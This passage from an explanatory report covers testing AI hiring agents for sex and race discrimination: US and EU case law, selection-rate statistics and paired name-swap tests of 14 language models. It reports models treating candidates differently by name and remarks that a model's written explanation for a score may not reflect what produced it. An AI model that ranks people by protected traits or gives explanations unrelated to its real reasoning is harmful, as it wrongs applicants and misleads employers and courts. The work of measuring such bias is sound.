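The applications also need enough variety to reveal discrimination based on combinations of traits, such as sex and parenthood. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company that tended to favour women overall allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. A paired test whose applications never mentioned children would not have detected the alleged discrimination.

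Testers also have to decide what to hold constant when they change an applicant's apparent sex. If an application mentions the applicant's wife, changing only the applicant's name from John to Mary also changes the apparent sexual orientation. Changing "wife" to "husband" as well keeps the orientation constant. Both tests are useful, because under *Bostock* an agent that penalises either change is treating someone worse partly because of sex. Testers should report the two results separately because they point to different faults in the agent.

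An accurate group average does not excuse discrimination either. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court found this discriminatory even though the average was correct, because any individual woman might die as early as a man. An agent has the same problem if it lowers women's scores because the employer's records accurately show that women left sooner.

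A paired test closely but imperfectly matches the but-for test. A name is only a signal of sex and carries other information, and the agent's decisions can vary by chance from run to run. Suppose the agent interviews the applicant in 30 of 100 runs under her own name and in 40 of 100 under a man's. Her name reduced her chances, but nobody can tell whether it changed the one decision she actually received.

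The 1991 Act offers a way around this difficulty by allowing Title VII claims where sex or another covered trait was a "motivating factor", even if it was not a but-for cause. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the applicant still wins the case but cannot get damages or the job. However, age discrimination claims require but-for cause, as do race claims under a separate law from 1866 (National Law Review, *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). The same paired-test result could therefore be sufficient for a woman's sex discrimination claim but not for a 60-year-old's age discrimination claim.

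Intent is the largest gap between the test and the claim. The employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they had dismissed the workers, but an employer whose agent has learned to disfavor women's names never chose that rule and may not know about it. The Court said that an employer who intentionally sets a rule that depends on sex is liable even without learning any applicant's sex. That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to an employer who doesn't know the rule exists.

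Applicants can also prove intent indirectly, using the steps set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she was qualified and lost out in circumstances that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the applicant tries to show that the reason is false. An employer might offer the agent's written explanation as its reason, but language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost any score, and the explanation may have little to do with what produced the score. If the agent criticises "limited leadership experience" in the woman's copy and praises the same experience in the man's, the explanation will not help the employer much.

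These rules protect majority and minority groups equally. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues. Some lower courts required plaintiffs like her to also show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Testers should therefore look for gaps in both directions, especially since the racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured reversed between model generations.

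### Equal protection and the purpose requirement

A constitutional claim has a different list of facts:

1. Government, federal, state or local, took the action.
2. The decision-maker acted at least partly for a discriminatory purpose.
3. The discrimination affected the person who is suing.

The first requirement rules out claims against private employers, but a city remains bound when it uses an agent that a private vendor built.

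The second requirement comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black candidates for the police force in Washington, D.C. argued that the selection criteria put them at a disadvantage. The Supreme Court held that discriminatory effects alone do not violate equal protection and that the candidates had to prove discriminatory purpose. Selection rates that would complete the first step of a Title VII case can therefore support an equal protection claim, but they are not enough to establish one.

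Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made the requirement stricter. Massachusetts considered every qualified veteran for state jobs ahead of every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, repeatedly ranked below men with lower test scores. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women when the case came before the Court, so the legislature almost certainly foresaw that the law would favor men. The Court still upheld it, holding that a discriminatory purpose means the decision-maker chose or reaffirmed a course of action at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on a group. By this standard, a city could keep the deduction for career breaks even if it knew that the deduction reduces the number of interviews women get, as long as that effect was no part of its reason for keeping it.

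Because officials rarely announce a discriminatory purpose, the U.S. Supreme Court listed indirect evidence that courts may consider in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977): how heavily the decision falls on one race, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure or the usual criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time. In that case, a developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black, and the village refused to rezone the land. The developer lost because the village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 and had followed its usual procedures. The Court said the case would have been far different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning on learning of the plans.

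For an agent, this evidence would mostly be in the city's files. A court might want to know whether officials skipped a test they normally require, whether they rewrote the instructions after seeing which applicants did well, and what they wrote to the vendor. A test of the agent can measure the size of the effect, but the officials' reasons for accepting it are likely to be found only in the files. If the applicant proves a discriminatory purpose, the city can still defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without that purpose. Rerunning her application under neutral instructions would help test that defense.

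### When statistics are enough

Courts have occasionally inferred purpose mainly from numbers. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), Rodrigo Partida challenged the selection of the grand jury that had indicted him in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. There were 870 such people. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican-Americans, and the actual number was 339. The standard deviation, which measures how much random selection would typically vary, follows from the usual formula:

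√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The shortfall was about 29 times that amount, so chance could not explain it. The U.S. Supreme Court added that the commissioners who chose the jurors used a highly subjective method and could easily recognise Spanish surnames. Together, these facts shifted the burden to the state, which never called the commissioners to explain their choices and lost. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that ruling out chance does not prove purpose and noting that three of the five commissioners were Mexican-American.

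Ten years later, a claim based on far more elaborate statistics failed. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. In one of the study's models, which accounted for 39 non-racial factors, a death sentence was 4.3 times as likely when the victim was White as when the victim was Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but still ruled against him. The majority reasoned that the study showed a risk that race had influenced some sentences, but not that anyone in McCleskey's own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

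The majority gave several reasons for treating the two kinds of case differently. The Georgia figures came from hundreds of juries, each weighing countless facts about one defendant. A jury commission or an employer, by contrast, makes many similar decisions over time, so a court can fairly attribute the pattern to it. A commission or an employer can also explain its figures, while the law bars jurors from testifying about their reasons. In addition, the Court demanded exceptionally clear proof before inferring an abuse of discretion in criminal justice.

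On most of these points, a hiring agent is closer to *Castaneda*. One model makes all the decisions from one page of instructions, using qualifications for a particular job, and the city can rerun it to investigate a gap. The court of appeals in McCleskey's case had also stressed that no two capital cases are exact duplicates, but a tester can make as many exact copies of an application as the budget allows. The comparison to *Castaneda* would be weaker for an agent that only advises hundreds of judges or caseworkers who make the final decisions.

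But Powell's objection applies more strongly to software than to the commissioners. The commissioners read the surnames themselves, so a consistent pattern in their decisions was reasonable evidence of what they intended. A consistent pattern in an agent's decisions is excellent evidence of how the agent works, but much weaker evidence that any official wanted it to work that way.

### What purpose can mean for a model

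A language model gives no reasons that a court can rely on, and the leading cases on discriminatory purpose all concern people. Legal scholars have looked for such purpose in three places.

*Reckless Discrimination* (Bornstein, 2017) proposes that employers who disregard an obvious risk of bias should be liable for intentional discrimination. Applied to agents, this would make an organisation liable if it saw its agent fail a discrimination test and changed nothing. The word "reaffirmed" in *Feeney* gives this some support, since renewing a contract after a failed test is a new decision. However, *Feeney* also says that awareness of consequences is not enough to show discriminatory purpose.

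Much should depend on which test the agent failed. If a comparison of selection rates shows that a deduction for career breaks disadvantages women, a city that keeps using the agent resembles Massachusetts with its preference for veterans. The case for finding intent is much stronger if a paired test shows that the agent marks applications down for having a woman's name, because the city is then knowingly applying a rule that depends on sex, as the employer did in *Manhart*. But relying on knowledge to show intent rewards organisations that never test. Those that do test also have limited options afterwards, because the 1991 Act bans adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricts discarding an employment test over its racial results.

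**What the designer chose.** Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because people must choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data, and those choices can leave a record. This fits the evidence allowed in *Arlington Heights*. Rejecting an equally accurate outcome measure because it would admit more women, for instance, would show a discriminatory purpose in the ordinary sense. Most choices are less incriminating. The makers of the health tool chose to predict costs, and nothing in the public findings suggests they wanted the resulting racial gap. The approach is also less useful for an employer or city that buys a finished language model, since another company chose the pretraining text for general purposes.

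**How the model uses the trait.** Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that deliberately feeding a protected characteristic into a model counts as disparate treatment, but that a model that accidentally learns old prejudices mostly escapes that doctrine. Constitutional law also treats direct use of a trait separately. Under *Feeney*, a court first asks whether a classification is itself based on gender, openly or covertly, and looks for a discriminatory purpose only if it isn't. A city whose software used sex as an input and gave women fewer points would be unlikely to succeed by arguing that nobody meant any harm.

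The difficult case is an agent that has no such column but still responds to women's names. One could call this a covert classification and treat a paired test as the proof. That would give testing its clearest legal role and avoid speculation about a model's intent. The objection is that no official adopted the classification, and the purpose requirement exists to identify wrongdoing by officials. Proxies make the line harder to draw, because a model can respond to word choice and activities that reveal gender without any single feature a court could point to. Treating the response as a covert classification seems most convincing once officials know the paired-test result, because both the classification and the knowledge are then present. Before that, an applicant for a city job would usually do better with a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

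### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Neither requires intent, so purpose is largely irrelevant. The same rules apply to public and private employers, so a city and a company that use the same agent face the same legal questions.

Under the definition that Deman quotes, direct discrimination means treating someone worse, because of a protected characteristic, than another person in a comparable position "is, has been or would be treated". The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, such as the one in the second copy of a paired test. Direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job.

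Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives use similar wording for traits such as sex, age and disability. Selection rates are useful evidence of disadvantage, but because the definition uses the word "would", an applicant need not always wait for figures about real people. A practice is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would do, so the justification test includes the question of alternatives, which US law leaves to its third step.

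Deman describes the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as product-safety regulation that deals with bias through technical obligations, while the older non-discrimination law still determines whether a particular result is unlawful.

EU law also gives claimants some help with opaque systems. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss*, a Danish case from 1989, employees could not tell how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The European Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to show that its pay system did not discriminate. The case concerned wages, so a court would have to extend it to cover recruitment. But the reasoning also fits a case where an employer has a gap in selection rates and cannot explain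 how its agent ranks people.

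## Comparing selection rates between groups

Calculating and comparing selection rates takes minutes, but the tester's choices about whom to count and how to interpret the result can reverse the conclusion about whether the agent discriminates.

### Deciding whom to count

The tester first has to decide who counts as an applicant, because the number of applicants is the denominator of every selection rate. In the running example, the agent interviewed 72 of 600 men and 36 of 400 women. Suppose it had asked some applicants for more information and 60 of the women never replied. If the tester dropped those 60 files as incomplete, the women's selection rate would rise from 9% to 10.6% (36 of 340), and its ratio to the men's rate would rise from 0.75 to 0.88. Dropping them would be a mistake if the agent had questioned women more often than men with similar files, because the questioning would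 then be part of the unequal treatment. It is safer to count everyone the agent assessed and list any exclusions separately.

Some people never show up in the data. Goodman, drawing on legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's work, warns that some tools remove applicants without keeping a record. Others never apply because nobody invited them. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the requirement doesn't apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a résumé bank or invite applications. An agent could therefore invite mostly men to apply, then interview men and women at equal rates, and the audit would show no disparity.

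The tester also needs to know each applicant's group, preferably from the applicant's own answer on a form. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) adopts the sex and race categories of the EEO-1, a workforce report that large companies file each year with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end the report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Without it, the city may have to define the categories itself.

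### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares each group with the group that the agent selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

For women in the running example, this ratio is 9% / 12% = 0.75. Under the EEOC's *§ 1607.4* (1978), part of the federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, but Title VII's own rules on disparate impact remain in force, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes.

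The same guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme made the applicant pool unusual.

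The impact ratio also depends on whether the tester counts selections or rejections. If an agent lets 99% of men and 95% of women through a first filter, the ratio of selection rates is 0.96, which looks close to equal, yet the agent rejects women five times as often as men. Selection rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.50, which looks like a large disparity, although the difference is one applicant in a hundred. Testers should report the rates next to the ratio.

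### Whether chance could explain the gap

A significance test asks how often a gap at least this large would arise if group membership made no difference. For large groups, the tester divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. In the running example, *p* is 10.8% and the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time, and this probability is called the p-value. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so this gap is not significant.

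The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so testers use Fisher's exact test for them. Suppose an agent selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The test treats the total of eight selections as fixed and counts the ways to divide them between the two groups. If sex made no difference, the probability of an even split of four and four would be 35%. Every other split is at least as uneven as the one that occurred, so the p-value is the remaining 65%.

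The two methods often disagree:

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | Not significant (p ≈ 0.65) |
| 72 of 600 | 36 of 400 | 0.75 | Fails | Not significant (1.5 standard errors) |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | Passes | Significant (7.1 standard errors) |

The four-fifths rule does not adjust for the number of people in each group. If the agent ignored sex and interviewed 108 of the 1,000 applicants, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher would still fall below 0.80 about one time in five. In the actual results, moving two interviews from men to women would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.81.

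Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because in a large enough sample almost any difference is statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 10.0% and 9.9% would differ by more than two standard errors. US courts use both methods and have not settled on one. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to require that a disparity also be practically significant.

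A confidence interval is more informative than either verdict. In the running example, the 95% interval for the impact ratio is about 0.51 to 1.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. The tester would need roughly 1,600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 12% and 9%.

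### Two or three standard deviations

Courts usually express significance in standard deviations, and many follow the guide in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The federal government had sued a school district near St. Louis for discriminating against Black teachers. Over the two school years after Title VII began to cover public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

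The two sides disagreed about the right comparison. Black teachers made up 15.4% of all teachers in the city and county of St. Louis, but only 5.7% in the county alone. The district wanted to leave out the city because its schools tried to maintain a teaching staff that was 50% Black. Using the same formula as in *Castaneda*, the results were:

| Share of Black teachers in the labour market | Expected hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall |
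|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | More than six standard deviations |
| 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | Less than two standard deviations |

The Court repeated its guideline from *Castaneda* that, in large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes it doubtful that the choices were random with respect to race. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time, and more than three about 0.3% of the time. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which labour market was relevant, and added that statistical proof does not always require precise calculations of significance.

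Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that even on the lower figure, the district had hired fewer than two-thirds of the Black teachers one would expect. In his view, this still pointed towards discrimination and did not rebut the government's other evidence. One of his law clerks calculated that random selection would produce such a large shortfall only about 5% of the time. Stevens's argument also applies to tests of agents. A gap of only 1.5 standard errors does not show that an employer's agent treats women fairly, particularly if the sample was too small to reveal much.

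The dispute over the labour market arose partly because there was no clear record of how many Black teachers had applied. The Court said that such data would be "very relevant". An employer that uses an agent can usually compile this data if it keeps the agent's logs and knows the applicants' groups.

### Scores without a cut-off

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, DCWP replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the city's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

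This method lets an auditor compare groups without knowing what cut-off employers will use, but it can miss a gap among the highest scores. Suppose that in the running example 306 of the 600 men and 194 of the 400 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 51% and 48.5%, a ratio of 0.95. But the employer interviews only the top 108 applicants, and at that cut-off the ratio is 0.75. An auditor who has the scores should also calculate the ratio at the cut-offs that employers actually use.

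Ties are another problem if the tool gives many applicants the same score. If 300 of 1,000 applicants score exactly 70 and the median is 70, none of them counts as above the median, even though they did as well as the typical applicant.

### Combinations of sex and race

Comparing men with women and then Black with White applicants can miss gaps between combinations of sex and race. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the agent selects 30 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 White men and 30 White women. The selection rate is 20% for each sex and for each race, yet Black women are a third as likely to be selected as Black men. DCWP therefore requires separate calculations for intersectional groups, which combine sex with race or ethnicity.

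Dividing the pool this way leaves some groups very small. In another of the city's illustrations, a tool screens the résumés of 2,571 people whose sex and race are known. White men have the highest selection rate, at 52.2% (215 of 412). Only Native American women fall below the four-fifths line, with 7 of 17 chosen and a ratio of 0.789. If the tool had chosen one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90.

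Black men in the same table narrowly pass the four-fifths rule, with 95 of 226 chosen and a ratio of 0.806. But their gap with White men is about 2.4 standard errors, while the gap for Native American women is only 0.9. An auditor who relied on the rule would flag the gap for Native American women but miss the one for Black men, which has more statistical support.

The result for Black men should also be read cautiously, because the table compares 13 groups with White men. If those comparisons were independent and the tool treated everyone equally, there would still be a 49% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides 5% by 13, and the gap for Black men would not be significant at that stricter level. The auditor should collect more data on Black men before deciding whether the tool discriminates against them.

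The reference group can be unreliable too. In the culture-fit illustration, Hispanic men (16 people) and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (four people) share the highest scoring rate, 75%. A lucky result for a few people can therefore lower every other group's ratio.

The city allows auditors to omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the group's size and rate. In the résumé illustration, this would remove the only ratio below 0.80. Omitting an unreliable figure is reasonable for one audit, but if every auditor does it, nobody learns how tools treat the smallest groups. The federal guidelines suggest using data from a longer period or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.

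### Combining jobs and employers

Auditors often pool data to get larger samples. DCWP allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different types of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling can hide a gap or even reverse it. In this invented example, the agent is harder on women in both jobs:

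| | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 91 of 400 (22.75%) | 1.30 |

The agent appears to favour women when the figures for both jobs are combined, because most women applied for the job in which interviews were easier to get. Statisticians call this reversal of the pattern within each job Simpson's paradox.

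Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within either job. If the agent interviewed 40% of both men and women who applied for Job A, and 10% of both for Job B, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's would be 1.00 for each job. But if 300 men and 100 women applied for Job A, and 100 men and 300 women applied for Job B, the combined rates would be 32.5% for men and 17.5% for women, a ratio of 0.54.

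Comparing men and women within each job before combining the results avoids this problem. In the table, women were 300 of the 400 applicants for Job A, so they would be expected to receive 93 of its 124 interviews if sex made no difference. They received 84. In Job B they received 7 instead of the expected 9.25. The total shortfall is 11.25 interviews, or about 2.4 standard deviations. This procedure, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, keeps most of the benefit of a larger sample without treating applicants for different jobs as one group.

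Selection rates can also be compared separately for each employer, because employers may give the same agent different instructions. A client that supplies only 1% of a vendor's pooled data could have a very large gap between groups without visibly changing the overall figures, so it should ask for its own.

Selective data can be just as misleading. The law firm Littler describes the city's concern that businesses might leave out certain periods or regions to improve their results. DCWP responded that the audit should explain any such limits. Brookings recommends that auditors also check whether anyone excluded observations, merged categories or filled in missing data.

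### When applicants' groups are unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. The city's résumé illustration leaves out 250 people for this reason. A tester can check how much omitting them matters by trying extreme assumptions. The women's ratio is 0.979, and it would still be 0.81 even if all 250 were women and the tool had rejected every one of them. The ratio for Black applicants, 0.84, is less secure. It would fall to 0.75 if 100 of the 250 were Black and the tool had chosen only 20 of them.

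An alternative is to infer each person's race from their surname and address. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies two numbers for each racial group:

probability of group given surname × share of that group living in the area

Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain surname are White, 25% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. An applicant with that name lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in every 10,000 White Americans, six in every 10,000 Black Americans and two in every 10,000 others. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its number per 10,000 gives 0.70 for White, 1.50 for Black and 0.10 for other groups. Dividing each product by their total gives a 65% probability that the applicant is Black and a 30% probability that the applicant is White.

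Mistakes in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 7,000 White and 3,000 Black people apply, and the agent selects 20% of the White applicants and 14% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The tester's method wrongly labels 10% of the White applicants as Black and 30% of the Black applicants as White. If these mistakes are unrelated to the agent's decisions, the tester will find selection rates of 19.25% and 15.5%, a ratio of 0.805, and the agent will pass.

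The tester can correct for this after measuring the error rates. A random sample of applicants who state their race shows what share of each label is correct, and then

measured gap = true gap × (share correct among "White" labels + share correct among "Black" labels − 1)

In the example, 87.5% of the "White" labels and 75% of the "Black" labels are correct, so the multiplier is 0.625. Dividing the measured gap of 3.75 points by 0.625 gives the true gap of 6 points.

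The correction fails if the agent also responds to addresses. If the agent marks down applicants from mainly Black neighbourhoods, the Black applicants whom the method labels correctly are also the ones it treats worst, so the measured gap can be larger than the true one. Error rates from one pool of applicants may also be wrong for another.

New York City bars inferred demographic data from its audits. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) contrasts this with the EEO-1 report, for which an observer could identify an employee's race. The city's approach avoids labelling errors, but an employer with too little data must use other employers' records or test data. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no standard for test data or statistical significance, so the auditor decides how much data is enough. Under the federal guidelines, if an employer has not collected the data and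 a group is underrepresented in a job, agencies may infer adverse impact.

### What could have caused the gap

Even complete data and a large sample don't show why the rates differ. The gap in the running example could have arisen in at least three ways:

- **The agent.** It would have interviewed 48 women, or 12%, but marked down women's names and rejected 12 of them.
- **The applicant pool.** The agent interviewed 36 of 300 women, or 12%, until a recruiting campaign attracted another 100 women who lacked the necessary experience.
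- **Differences in qualification.** A smaller share of the women met a real requirement of the job, as in the earlier example of the licence.

A tester who has the applications can compare people with similar qualifications, which would help to separate these explanations. But choosing what to hold constant requires judgement. If the job doesn't need a particular qualification, adjusting for it would hide the effect of an unnecessary requirement. Adjusting for the agent's own scores would be worse, because men and women with equal scores would get interviews at equal rates even if the agent had first taken five points off every woman's score.

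## Changing only the applicant's name: paired tests of language models

A paired test can show whether applicants' names contribute to a gap in selection rates. Economists developed this method to study human employers, and their results are the usual benchmark for language models.

### What the method found in human employers

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some carried names far more common among White Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others carried names far more common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. About 6.5% of the résumés with Black-sounding names led to a callback, compared with about 9.7% of those with White-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names were therefore 50% more likely to receive a callback, a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

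Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger version, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) put the disadvantage of a Black-sounding name in that study at 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues use 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation.

Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. Another review found that discrimination against older applicants and applicants with disabilities was at least as severe. Most tests of language models still cover only race and sex, probably because a name can signal both.

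### Running the test on a model

Gao and colleagues followed the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as they could, with a language model in place of the employer:

1. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job they built four fictitious candidates, with schools and past employers that suited the area and industry.
3. They made two copies of each candidate, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Everything else stayed the same, including age and sex.
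4. They showed the model the job and one copy at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a one-word answer on whether to advance the candidate to a phone call.
5. They counted the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.

This gave 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, advanced only the White-named copy in 953 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 443. It treated both copies alike in the other 22,628. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

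McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain that imbalance. It leaves out the pairs that agree, because those pairs favour neither name. If names made no difference, each disagreeing pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the 1,396 pairs would split into roughly 698 and 698. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

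Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 186 effectively rules out chance. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole jobs 2,000 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

Paired tests need far fewer applications than comparisons of selection rates, because differences in qualifications cancel out within each pair. In the running example, a gap of 3 points among 1,000 real applicants could easily have been chance. Suppose instead that a tester submits each of 400 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and the agent interviews only the man in 20 pairs and only the woman in 8. That is also a gap of 3 points, but it is statistically significant (χ² = 11²/28 ≈ 4.3).

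### Fourteen models

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the study that favoured White names. In the table, a negative gap means the model favoured Black names. The last column is the flip rate, calculated from the counts beside it.

| Model | Candidates advanced | Gap (points) | Only White-named copy advanced | Only Black-named copy advanced | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
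| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |
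| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | 5.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |

The four smallest gaps are not statistically significant, and those for Gemini and Grok lose significance after a correction for testing 14 models. That leaves seven models with a clear preference for Black names.

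The researchers found a similar pattern for sex, using 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Under *Ames*, an employer cannot defend against a discrimination claim by showing that a model favoured Black or female candidates.

GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest gap in the table, yet its decision changed in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396. The changes in the two directions nearly balanced, so McNemar's test shows no significant difference (χ² ≈ 0.6). Under the but-for test, each of those candidates could still have a complaint if the name caused the change. Some of the changes may be random variation. Gao and colleagues reduced such variation by setting the models to give their most likely answer, but they report no repeat runs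 to show how much remained.

The comparison with human employers also needs care because GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of all candidates, including roughly 92% of those with White names and 90% of those with Black names. Gao and colleagues point out that the model's gap of 2.12 points is larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment. The relative gap was much larger in the 2004 experiment, where Black-sounding names got only two-thirds as many callbacks as White-sounding ones. Employers with few interviews to offer could not use a screener that advances nine in ten candidates, and the model's gap might be quite different if it had to advance fewer.

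Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction reversed because developers changed their post-training, first overcorrecting for the old bias and later moving towards neutrality. This is a conjecture, because they didn't compare any model before and after post-training. Their panel also includes only one model from 2023, and the models differ in size and pretraining data. Two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, so a model's release date doesn't determine its gap.

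### Other tests of hiring decisions

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, also tested GPT-3.5 but found a different result for sex. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drew the qualifications at random from realistic distributions, gave each résumé one randomly chosen name, and had the model score it from 0 to 100. The test was randomised rather than paired. It can measure an average gap between groups, because their qualifications are equal on average, but it can't produce a flip rate, because no résumé was scored under more than one name.

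On a 100-point scale, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. These small differences can affect who is hired because many scores lie close to any cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would be hired. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar White men, White women's 1.4 points higher, and Black men's 1.4 points lower.

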